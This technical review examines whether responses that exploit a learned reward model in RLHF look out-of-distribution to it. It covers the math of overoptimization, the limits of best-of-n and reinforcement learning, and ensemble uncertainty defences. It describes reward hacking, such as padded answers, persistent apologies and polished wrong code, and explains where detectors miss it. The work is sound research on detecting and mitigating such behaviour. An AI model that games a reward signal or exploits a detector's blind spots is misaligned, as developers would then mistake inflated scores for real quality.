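# Whether responses that exploit a reward model look out-of-distribution to it

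## Reward models, exploited responses and the meanings of "out-of-distribution"

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number estimating how good the response is. Developers fit it to human judgements, then either train a language model to produce high-scoring responses or generate many responses and keep the top scorer. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. Because the estimate has errors, searching for high scores also turns up responses that score well because of an error. Many proposed defences assume that such responses are "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the material the reward model learned from, and that this leaves some trace in its scores or internal states. The term has several meanings, and a response can be out-of-distribution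 in one sense but not in another.

### From pairwise comparisons to a score

Annotators can usually pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write an ideal one, so the training data come in pairs. For a prompt $x$, the annotator sees two responses and marks one of them, $y_w$, as preferred to the other, $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, links these choices to the score $r$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give the probability of the observed choice as

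$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the weights to maximize the probability the formula gives to the annotators' choices.

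The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a given prompt does not change the fit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes the raw scores of two reward models incomparable, and they added a small penalty during training that pulls each pair's scores towards a common zero. The formula also constrains scores only for the responses that annotators compared, and the scores of other responses depend on how the network generalizes.

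### How optimization uses the score, and where it goes wrong

The score of the learned reward model is the *proxy reward*. Optimization against it usually starts from a supervised fine-tuned model, the *SFT policy*, which has learned to imitate good demonstrations. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model regarded as a distribution over responses.) The simplest method is *best-of-n*: draw n responses from the policy and return the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead, usually with the objective

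$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the new policy puts more probability on responses that the SFT policy rarely gave. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Best-of-n needs no such term because its divergence cannot exceed $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.2 for n = 512 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

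To see what happens to true quality under this pressure, researchers need a second measure, the *gold reward*, which stands in for it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs, most of which they used to train proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under best-of-n followed

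$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and under reinforcement learning $R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy and its data. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at twice that distance, so four times the divergence that gave the best result wipes out the whole gain. *Overoptimization* is the stretch beyond the peak, where the proxy reward rises and the gold reward falls.

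Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early, because the gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

### Three ways to identify an exploited response

An *exploited response* is one that optimization favours because the proxy reward overrates it relative to the gold reward. The proxy score alone cannot show that a response is overrated, so every experiment on the subject depends on its source of gold rewards.

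A gold reward model can score any response at little cost, but using one means treating another learned model's output as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their 2022 design therefore leaves out one source of overoptimization, the mismatch between what annotators label as better and what people want. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

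Checking answers exactly avoids the need for a learned judge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ran best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and scored each response only on whether its final answer was right. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks further from the reward model's competence, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. This check works only for tasks with a definite answer, and it ignores everything else about a response.

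The remaining option is to take the label from a person or another language model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's verdicts as the gold reward for methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies and PaLM-2, a general language model not trained on those data. They asked PaLM-2 about each pair in both orders and took a majority vote. They found more overoptimization with PaLM-2 as the judge, which suggests that a judge trained on the proxy's data misses some of the proxy's mistakes. The choice of labeller can also bias a test of detectors.

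### Out-of-distribution relative to what

A response is unusual only relative to a *reference distribution*, a set of responses that defines what counts as ordinary. The literature uses at least three such distributions.

The preference data are the most direct choice, because the reward model learned its scores from them. Samples from the SFT policy are easier to get, since anyone with the model can generate them, whereas the preference data behind a published reward model may be unavailable. The pretraining text is the broadest choice. It shaped the internal features that the reward model uses to compute its score, and a response with no close match in the preference data may still be of a kind that the network processed millions of times in pretraining.

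One response from the GSM8K experiment shows that whether a response counts as out-of-distribution can depend on which distribution it is compared with. The response works through a problem about three people's laundry in numbered steps, halves the wrong quantity and arrives at 50 pounds instead of 100. It also leaves out the marker that the prompt required before the final number. The reward model ranked it first of 1,000 candidates. Yu and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for unfamiliarity, which they had derived from the policy's samples on GSM8K training problems, and the response dropped to 996th. They think the missing marker is the likely reason. The response was therefore unusual compared with the policy's own samples. It was probably quite ordinary compared with preference data for a general assistant, since chatty step-by-step solutions are common there and the answer marker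 is a convention of this benchmark. It would not look strange compared with pretraining text either.

Yu and colleagues describe the policy's samples as a practical stand-in for the reward model's training data, but how closely the two match varies with the experiment. They are nearly the same in Gao and colleagues' set-up, because the gold model labelled pairs of responses that the policy itself had generated. They differ more in the dialogue experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, where a 52-billion-parameter model generated the responses in the preference data and the policy was a much smaller model from another family.

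Best-of-n draws every candidate from the starting policy, so the response it returns may be of a rare kind but cannot strictly lie outside that policy's distribution. If a kind of response makes up one draw in a thousand, best-of-512 returns it at most about half the time, which is far more often than the policy does in a single draw. "Leaving the distribution" must therefore mean moving to thinly covered regions, which is a matter of degree.

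### Missing data, noisy labels and wrong labels

Unlike distance from the data, which describes a response, uncertainty describes an estimate. It has two components that are easy to confuse in a reward model's output. Suppose the Bradley-Terry formula gives 50% for a pair of responses. Annotators may have judged thousands of similar pairs and split evenly, because the responses are equally good or because people's tastes differ. Or the data may contain nothing similar, and 50% is a default. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from limited data and would shrink with more of it. The split among annotators is label noise, which a larger dataset measures more precisely but doesn't remove.

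Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on labels that always followed the gold reward, and again on labels drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The random draw reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, but the highest gold reward that optimization could reach still rose with the number of comparisons $M$, almost linearly in $\sqrt{\log M}$, as it had with clean labels. More comparisons reduced the reward model's uncertainty from limited data, although individual labels stayed just as noisy. In the textbook case that Liu and colleagues review, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the standard error of an estimated score difference, provided the new comparisons bear on that difference.

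Some label errors do not average out. If annotators reliably favour a confident tone whether or not the answer is right, the reward model will learn that preference accurately, and more labels of the same kind will reduce the uncertainty in its estimate. This bias is neither epistemic uncertainty nor noise in the usual sense, so a perfect measure of either would miss it.

Researchers have tried three kinds of signal as warnings of exploitation. The first is *ensemble disagreement*, the spread of the scores that several reward models give to one response. The second is an uncertainty estimate from a single reward model. The third is whether the response is a *latent outlier*, meaning that its internal representation in the reward model lies far from those of the reference distribution. Defences commonly use such a signal to compute a *lower-confidence-bound reward*, the proxy reward minus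 a multiple of the uncertainty estimate, which lowers the reward for responses whose scores are uncertain.

### Two accounts of overoptimization

Most of these defences rely on the *off-support account*, which holds that overoptimization happens because the policy leaves the region covered by the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues argue for it partly by elimination. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy reward would always raise the gold reward on average, though by less than it raised the proxy. Because the gold reward eventually fell, they expect that failures outside the training distribution are mostly responsible. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may extrapolate and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. The conjecture is sensible,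 but they did not measure how far the responses were from the training data, and noise with a different distribution could also make the gold reward fall.

Later work often assumes this account is correct. Yu and colleagues write that a larger n selects atypical responses from outside the reward model's training distribution, and that these score well because of spurious correlations. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) incorporates the account into its definition of the "reward-model generalization gap", which is the difference between how well a model predicts preferences under the distribution that generated the comparisons and how well it does so under the optimized policy.

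According to the *shared-error account*, optimization exploits confident errors that reward models share, including errors they learned from the data. Gao and colleagues also describe a mechanism for this. Length may correlate with quality in the training data only because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model that learns to favor length will then reward padding, and padded answers need not be longer than those it was trained on. Other models trained on the same comparisons are likely to make the same mistake.

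The two accounts overlap, since several models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, but they call for different remedies. If the problem is missing coverage, it makes sense to keep the policy close to the training data or to collect comparisons on the kinds of responses it now produces. But if the labels are biased, new ones from the same annotators will have the same bias.

### Four cases

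The reference distribution is now the preference data. An exploited response can be near that data or far from it, and uncertainty can be low or high in either case, which gives four possible combinations. Eisenstein and colleagues provide reasonable examples of two, but the evidence for the other two is thinner.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a possible case of "near and uncertain" in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They prepared three versions of a policy with increasing pressure to stay close to a reference model, then optimized each against an ensemble of three reward models. The version under the most pressure gave responses closest to the average representation of the preference data, but the reward models' scores for them differed the most (a mean spread of 2.09, against 1.80 for the version under the least pressure). This is weak evidence, because three items fall into a predicted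 order by chance one time in six, and the paper's introduction contradicts its own measurement by placing the same responses in sparse regions of the training data.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes an example of the "near and confident" case. A reward model had learned in training to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy came to apologize persistently, and the training run collapsed.

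| Position of the exploited response | Example | Does uncertainty give a warning? | Bearing on the off-support account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the data, uncertain | An off-topic reply that one reward model scores well and the ensemble marks down (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Yes | Fits it |
| Far from the data, confident | Summaries that double in length under RLHF, well beyond those in the preference data, with every reward model in favour (Eisenstein and colleagues) | No | Fits it |
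| Near the data, uncertain | Responses close to the average of the preference data on which three reward models disagree (Sahoo and colleagues; weak evidence) | Yes | Counts against it |
| Near the data, confident | Apologies that the reward model learned to overrate (*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*; a candidate only) | No | Counts against it |

Most defences based on uncertainty are designed for the case in the top row. They fail in the second row's case because the lower-confidence-bound reward subtracts almost nothing when all the models give similar scores. This failure is still consistent with the off-support account, since the long summaries are unlike the preference data and the uncertainty estimate did not reflect that distance. A detector that measured distance directly might still catch them.

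A policy can move far from the preference data while its individual responses still resemble replies in that data. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the share of dialogue replies in list format rose from roughly 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% after RLHF, and that the ensemble did nothing to prevent it. But because the preference data already contained many list-format replies, there would be no good reason for a detector that looks at one response at a time to flag such a reply by format alone.

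The bottom row poses the serious problem for the off-support account. If a response resembles well-covered examples and the reward model confidently overrates it, distance from the data does not explain the error, and a better measure of distance or uncertainty would not help. The apology case belongs in this row only if apologetic responses were common among the comparisons and the model was highly confident in its scores for them. A policy that apologizes in every reply may be far from the data even though the reward model learned to favor apologies from that data. Classifying such a case requires an experiment that measures distance and uncertainty on the same responses and scores them with a gold reward that does not share the proxy's error.

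## Why optimization should favour responses the reward model is unsure about

When someone picks the highest of many noisy estimates, the winner usually owes part of its lead to luck, and noisier estimates are more likely to be far too high by chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It suggests that a search for high proxy rewards will turn up a disproportionate number of responses whose scores are unreliable, which is one reason to treat a reward model's uncertainty as a warning sign.

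### Selection among noisy scores

Write the proxy reward of a response as $t = q + e$, where $q$ is its quality (the gold reward) and $e$ is the reward model's error. Suppose that the two are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variance 1 for quality and $s^2$ for the error. Scores then have variance $1+s^2$, and error contributes the share $s^2/(1+s^2)$ of it. With normal distributions the same share applies to any particular score, so the expected error of a response that scores $t$ is

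$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid t] = t\,\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}.$$

The reward model in this example is unbiased over all responses, but on average it overrates the high-scoring ones, and the overrating increases with the score.

Now suppose the size of the error differs between responses. The reward model scores half of the policy's responses fairly precisely, with $s = 0.5$, and the other half badly, with $s = 2$. Quality has the same distribution in both halves. At a score of exactly 3, the reward model overrates responses in the first half by 0.6 on average and those in the second by 2.4. About 9% of responses in the second, noisier half score at least 3, against 0.4% in the first, so the noisier half makes up about 96% of all responses scoring at least 3. Its share is 64% among responses scoring at least 1 and over 99.9% among those scoring at least 5. Reaching a score of 3 doesn't take much searching,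 since about one response in 21 from this mixture scores that high. These figures are calculated from assumed distributions, not measured on a real reward model.

If $s$ were known for each response, a lower-confidence-bound reward could undo the effect. At a score of 3, subtracting $1.2\,s$ removes exactly the right amount from each kind of response, 0.6 from the precise kind and 2.4 from the noisy kind. The same multiple works for both only because their values of $s$, 0.5 and 2, are reciprocals. At a score of 6 the right multiple would be 2.4, so a fixed multiple corrects too little as optimization reaches higher scores.

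### What the argument assumes

Optimization can favour responses the reward model is unsure about only if the size of the error, $s$, varies across responses. If $s$ were the same for all of them, the response with the highest score would also have the highest expected quality, and a penalty based on $s$ would lower every score equally without changing which response is chosen.

The uncertainty estimate also has to track the size of the errors. The $s$ in the formula is the real spread of the errors, which nobody can observe without gold rewards. Defences instead use an estimate they can compute, such as ensemble disagreement, but an error that all the models in an ensemble share doesn't add to their disagreement.

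The last assumption is that errors are independent of quality and average zero within each kind of response. Suppose instead that the second kind had the same small random error as the first, $s = 0.5$, but that the reward model overrated every response of that kind by 2 points. By the same arithmetic, that kind would make up about 98% of the responses scoring at least 3, and its scores would be no more variable than the first kind's. Optimization favours responses that the reward model overrates for any reason, so the prediction that exploited responses will look uncertain holds only to the extent that large random errors are the main cause of overrating.

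### When selection lowers the gold reward

The winner's curse inflates the selected response's score, but overoptimization also requires the gold reward to fall. In the mixture above, it barely falls. Expected quality is about 0.85 at a score of 2, 0.81 at 3, 0.84 at 4 and 1.0 at 5. Over most of this range, further search hardly changes quality because the rising share of noisy responses cancels the benefit of higher scores.

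Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out when additional search does harm. They rank a policy's responses by proxy reward and plot the average quality at each percentile. Best-of-n depends on the reward model only through this curve, and mostly on the top 1/n of the curve. Quality can decline with n only if the curve turns down somewhere. Independent, normally distributed errors of constant size never make it turn down. Heavy-tailed errors, for which extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, eventually make it turn down. A very high score is then almost no evidence of quality, and if quality is bounded, best-of-n ends up no better than a single random draw. In one set of simulations with heavy-tailed errors, raising the correlation between proxy and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 only moved the peak in quality from n = 12 to n = 32.

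Gao and colleagues argued for the off-support account by elimination, but they considered only normally distributed errors. Heavy-tailed errors offer another explanation for the decline, and its derivation doesn't involve the training data.

A reward model's errors can also be larger for bad responses than for good ones. When Gui and colleagues simulated normally distributed errors that grew as response quality fell, best-of-n performance peaked between n = 4 and n = 32 and then declined in four of six cases. In the worst case, it finished below random selection. One of the failing reward models had a rank accuracy of 83%, so good average accuracy did not rule out the problem.

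Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the version with right and wrong answers. Suppose correct responses have the higher mean score, $\mu_c > \mu_w$, but incorrect ones have the wider spread, $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$. With few draws the difference in means decides which group supplies the winner, and with many draws the difference in spread does. The best incorrect response catches up with the best correct one at roughly

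$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

For means one point apart and spreads of 1 and 1.5, this gives $n^\star \approx 7$, but if the wider spread is 1.25, it gives about 3,000. The formula approximates the crossover and doesn't locate the best n exactly, but it suggests that a modest difference in error size can greatly change the n at which damage begins. An accurate uncertainty penalty would be especially useful here, because the responses with more variable scores are also the worse ones.

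### How unusual a best-of-n response can be

Besides uncertainty, the other proposed warning sign is that responses exploiting the reward model are unusual. For best-of-n, there is a strict limit on how often this can be true.

Suppose a detector flags a fraction $a$ of ordinary samples from the policy, by whatever criterion. Best-of-n returns one of its n draws, so it can return a flagged response only if it has drawn at least one. The probability of a flagged output is therefore at most

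$$1-(1-a)^n.$$

If a detector flags 1% of ordinary samples, it can flag at most 15% of best-of-n responses at n = 16 and 99% at n = 512. The rate reaches these limits only if flagged responses always outscore the rest. The limits follow from arithmetic, so they hold for every reward model and detector. They also hold on average when the flag rate varies between prompts.

Gui and colleagues also prove that if a reward model mis-scores a fraction $\delta$ of responses, in any way, the average quality of best-of-n output changes by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ times the range of possible quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues, without a formula, that whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on how often the starting policy produces it and on the number of draws. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates the effect of increasing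 n, using 60,000 candidate summaries and a proxy that equals the true reward except at the very top of its range, where the scores are deliberately misleading. Best-of-n became more likely to pick a bad summary as n grew.

Suppose that 40% of the responses selected at n = 16 exploit the reward model. A detector that flags 1% of the policy's ordinary responses will flag at most 15% of the selected ones, so it can catch at most 37% of the exploits. Widespread damage at small n therefore cannot come mainly from responses that are unusual for that policy, though a loss of a few percentage points could.

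Best-of-n sampling can make responses worse even at small n. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Dubois and colleagues that with 25% label noise, about the level of disagreement among real annotators, best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16. Gui and colleagues provide more detailed evidence from public data with 32 responses per prompt, for 13 learned reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 pairings of model and task, the top eighth of responses by proxy reward was less accurate than the average response. All six were on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

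The reward model Starling-7B was among the worst. Accuracy peaked at n = 1 and fell 16.5 points by n = 32, and the top eighth of its ranking was 15.7 points less accurate than average. A detector that flags 1% of all responses can flag at most 8% of that top eighth. Even if all the flagged programs were wrong, they would account for at most 8 of the 15.7 points, so the rest must come from programs that were ordinary for the models that wrote them.

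The wrong programs at the top of the rankings fit that description. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to parse, define the requested function and document it. Gui and colleagues call them polished rather than malformed, and caution that these are correlations. Starling-7B's rank accuracy on this task was 39%, which is worse than chance, so it seems to misjudge code in general rather than have a rare flaw that optimization had to search for.

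### Ordinary for the policy, unusual for the reward model

The limit applies only when the flag rate $a$ is measured on samples from the policy that generates the candidates. Responses that are ordinary for that policy may still be unusual relative to the preference data. If a detector built on those data flags half of the policy's ordinary samples, the limit is 75% at n = 2 and 94% at n = 4, so it rules out very little. Damage at small n can therefore still fit the off-support account when the reward model and the policy come from different sources.

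Another experiment by Gui and colleagues is probably an example. They generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and scored them with the reward model Tulu-3 8B. In the normal format, which includes the question, accuracy showed no statistically reliable decline. When they gave the reward model each answer alone, as though a user had written it, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 points by n = 256. Average quality began to fall near the 75th percentile of scores, much too early for one-in-a-hundred responses to be the cause.

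The answers were the same in both conditions, so they could not have become less typical of the policy. The input to the reward model changed, and its training presumably included few examples with an answer where the user's message normally goes. When Gui and colleagues restored the usual chat format but replaced the question with a placeholder, the decline shrank to 0.8 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The odd format is therefore a more likely cause of the decline than the missing question, although they did not measure how far either kind of input was from the preference data.

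### The looser limit for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so counting draws does not limit it, but the KL divergence from the SFT policy does. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that two distributions cannot become easier to tell apart when every response is reduced to a single label, "flagged" or "not flagged". If the optimized policy produces flagged responses at rate $b$, then

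$$b\log\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\log\frac{1-b}{1-a} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big).$$

If the detector flags every response a policy produces, $b = 1$ and the left side becomes $\log(1/a)$. For $a = 1\%$ this is $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats, the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural. Once the divergence exceeds that value, the detector could flag any share of the policy's responses, including all of them.

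The table compares the two methods at equal divergence, using the best-of-n formula from the previous section. All the entries are calculated for a detector that flags 1% of ordinary samples.

| Draws (n) | KL divergence of best-of-n, in nats | Highest possible share of flagged output, best-of-n | Highest possible share for any policy at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% | 26% |
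| 16 | 1.84 | 15% | 55% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% | 80% |
| 512 | 5.24 | 99% | 100% |

For the same divergence, reinforcement learning can concentrate on a rare kind of response much more than best-of-n can. At a divergence of 1.84 nats, it could turn a kind of response that made up 1% of outputs into the majority. Damage early in a reinforcement-learning run is therefore weaker evidence against unusual responses being the cause than damage from best-of-n at small n.

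### Coverage and the cost of drawing more

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the same trade-off in terms of *coverage*, which is how readily the starting policy already produces good responses. They compare best-of-n with a better policy $\pi^\star$ and define the coverage coefficient as

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star}\!\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

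where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy. A smaller coefficient means better coverage. For example, if the starting policy answers a question correctly 5% of the time and $\pi^\star$ gives those same correct answers in the same proportions but never a wrong one, then $C = 20$.

Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary samples from the starting policy, and let rewards run from 0 to $R_{\max}$. Once n is large enough relative to $C$, the gold reward of best-of-n falls short of that of $\pi^\star$ by at most a constant times

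$$\frac{R_{\max}\, C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term shrinks as n grows because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second term grows because more draws also make it more likely that the top-scoring response is one the reward model has overrated.

The second term comes from an argument closely related to the one that limits flagged output. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the starting policy. The mean squared error on selected responses is therefore at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and the average error is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound on the average error is 0.2 at n = 16. At n = 512 the bound is above 1, so it has no effect, because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

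Huang and colleagues also prove that the growth with n can happen. They construct cases in which the reward model errs on responses that the starting policy rarely gives, and best-of-n finds those responses once n is large. These cases show that errors on rare responses can cause overoptimization, but not that they usually do.

As n grows, the most damaging errors shift from common, moderate ones to rare, large ones. Suppose one reward model overrates 1 response in 16 by 0.2, and another overrates 1 in 400 by 1 point. Both have $\varepsilon = 0.05$. If an overrated response is always selected when one appears, the selected responses at n = 16 are overrated by an average of 0.13 for the first model and 0.04 for the second. At n = 512, the averages are 0.20 and 0.72.

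Like Yu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues describe rare responses as the ones the reward model is more likely to get wrong. Huang and colleagues' upper bound doesn't require this, since it depends only on the average error. The bound also measures rarity against the starting policy. If the reward model was trained on another model's responses, $\varepsilon$ may be large even on samples that are ordinary for the starting policy, and then the bound's second term is large from the first few draws.

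Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the choice of the top scorer with a random draw in which a response has probability

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, $\beta$ sets the degree of caution and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. No response can become more than about $R_{\max}/\beta$ times as likely as before, however many candidates the method draws, so its guarantee does not weaken as n grows. Despite its name, the method does not estimate how uncertain the reward model is about a particular response. Yu and colleagues object that it restrains all unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is wrong about them. They instead penalize each response by its own prediction error.

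Huang and colleagues tested both selection rules on GSM8K with up to 8,192 draws from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than the starting policy, while their method, with $\beta$ tuned, was 0.9% more accurate. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n was 12% and 13% more accurate than the starting policy, about the same as their method. At 8,192 draws, the limit on flagged output is practically 100% in every case. Best-of-n had the same access to rare responses each time, and whether it lost accuracy depended on the reward model.

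## Disagreement between reward models

Correcting for noisy scores requires an estimate of the likely size of the error in each response's score. The most common estimate is ensemble disagreement, the spread of scores across several reward models trained for the same task. Models trained with different random choices should agree on scores that the training comparisons determine and differ on the rest, so the spread is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty.

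### Building an ensemble

The models in an ensemble differ only if something in their training differs. The easiest thing to vary is the fine-tuning seed, the random number that sets the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. Developers can also give each model a different sample of the comparisons. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, randomly gave each comparison a weight of either 2 or 0, separately for each model, so each learned from about half the data. Varying the pretraining seed takes the most compute, because developers have to pretrain the underlying language model from scratch for each seed.

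Several methods reduce the computation that an ensemble of reward models requires. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their output layers, or in small trainable modules (LoRA adapters) added to it. In a comparison the paper cites, the adapters protected better against exploitation. Another method averages the weights of several reward models into a single model. This may make the score more reliable, but it produces only one score per response, so disagreement can't be measured.

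The scores also need a common scale, because the Bradley-Terry formula allows each model's scores for a prompt to be shifted by a different constant. Eisenstein and colleagues used a penalty in training to reduce these shifts. For models that are already trained, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, subtract one constant from each model's scores and divide by another, estimating both on separate data. They note that this does not remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt, which add to the measured disagreement.

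### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of one response into a single reward. Mean optimization uses their average,

$$R_\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i .$$

Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score,

$$R_{\mathrm{WCO}} = \min_i R_i ,$$

and uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

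$$R_{\mathrm{UWO}} = R_\mu - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i - R_\mu\big)^2 .$$

The last formula is a lower-confidence-bound reward that uses the variance as its uncertainty estimate. Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement and is unrelated to the KL penalty.

Suppose four reward models score two responses. The first model badly overrates response A, and all four roughly agree on response B.

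| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.59 |

A has the higher mean because one large error outweighs three sensible scores. B scores higher under both worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization. With $\lambda = 0.1$, however, A would have the higher uncertainty-weighted reward, at 1.7 versus about 1.6 for B. The right $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

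If the first model's scores for this prompt were all 4 points lower, it would fit the training comparisons equally well. The four scores for A would all be 1.0, and those for B would be −2.2, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.6. A's mean would still be 0.4 higher than B's. But the other two methods would now rank A first as well, because the offset would hide the disagreement about A and create a false one about B. Such offsets don't change the mean's ranking, but any method that uses disagreement needs them removed.

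If all four models gave A a score of 5.0, each of the three methods would give it a reward of 5.0.

### An early test of disagreement against error

Gleave and Irving asked whether the members of a reward-model ensemble disagree most where the ensemble is most wrong. They trained one reward model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its preference probabilities as ground truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels sampled from those probabilities. For each pair of summaries, they measured how much the ensemble's members disagreed about which was better and how far the ensemble's prediction was from the ground truth.

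The rank correlation between disagreement and error was positive but weak. It rose from 0.25 with three models to 0.36 with 42, and a correlation of 0.36 explains about 13% of the variance. If the two quantities followed a joint normal distribution with that rank correlation, the tenth of pairs with the most disagreement would contain about a quarter of the tenth with the largest errors. A random tenth of pairs would contain about a tenth of them.

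The ensemble's disagreement was also of little use for choosing which comparisons to label. Gleave and Irving's algorithm took 16 unlabelled comparisons at a time and requested a human label for the one on which the ensemble disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

They suspected that the models were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained network. Fine-tuning needs relatively few labels because it changes that network only slightly, which also leaves little room for the models to differ. They suggested pretraining several networks, and also thought that thousands of ensemble members might be enough.

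These summaries came from an existing dataset, and no policy had been optimized against the ensemble. The correlation therefore describes ordinary errors, in which scores can be too high or too low. Responses that exploit a reward model are a selected group whose scores are much too high, and disagreement could be more or less strongly correlated with error among them.

### Ensembles against overoptimization

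Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models under optimization pressure, following the design of Gao and colleagues but using public models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, supplied the gold reward and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same data with different fine-tuning seeds.

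People often disagree about which response is better, so the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed. They then optimized against single proxies and against the ensemble, using best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

For best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three ensemble methods improved the final gold reward over the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones (the paper's abstract gives 70% as the largest gain). Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization showed no overoptimization. Mean optimization overoptimized when the labels were noisy, as the example above suggests, because one faulty model can raise the average.

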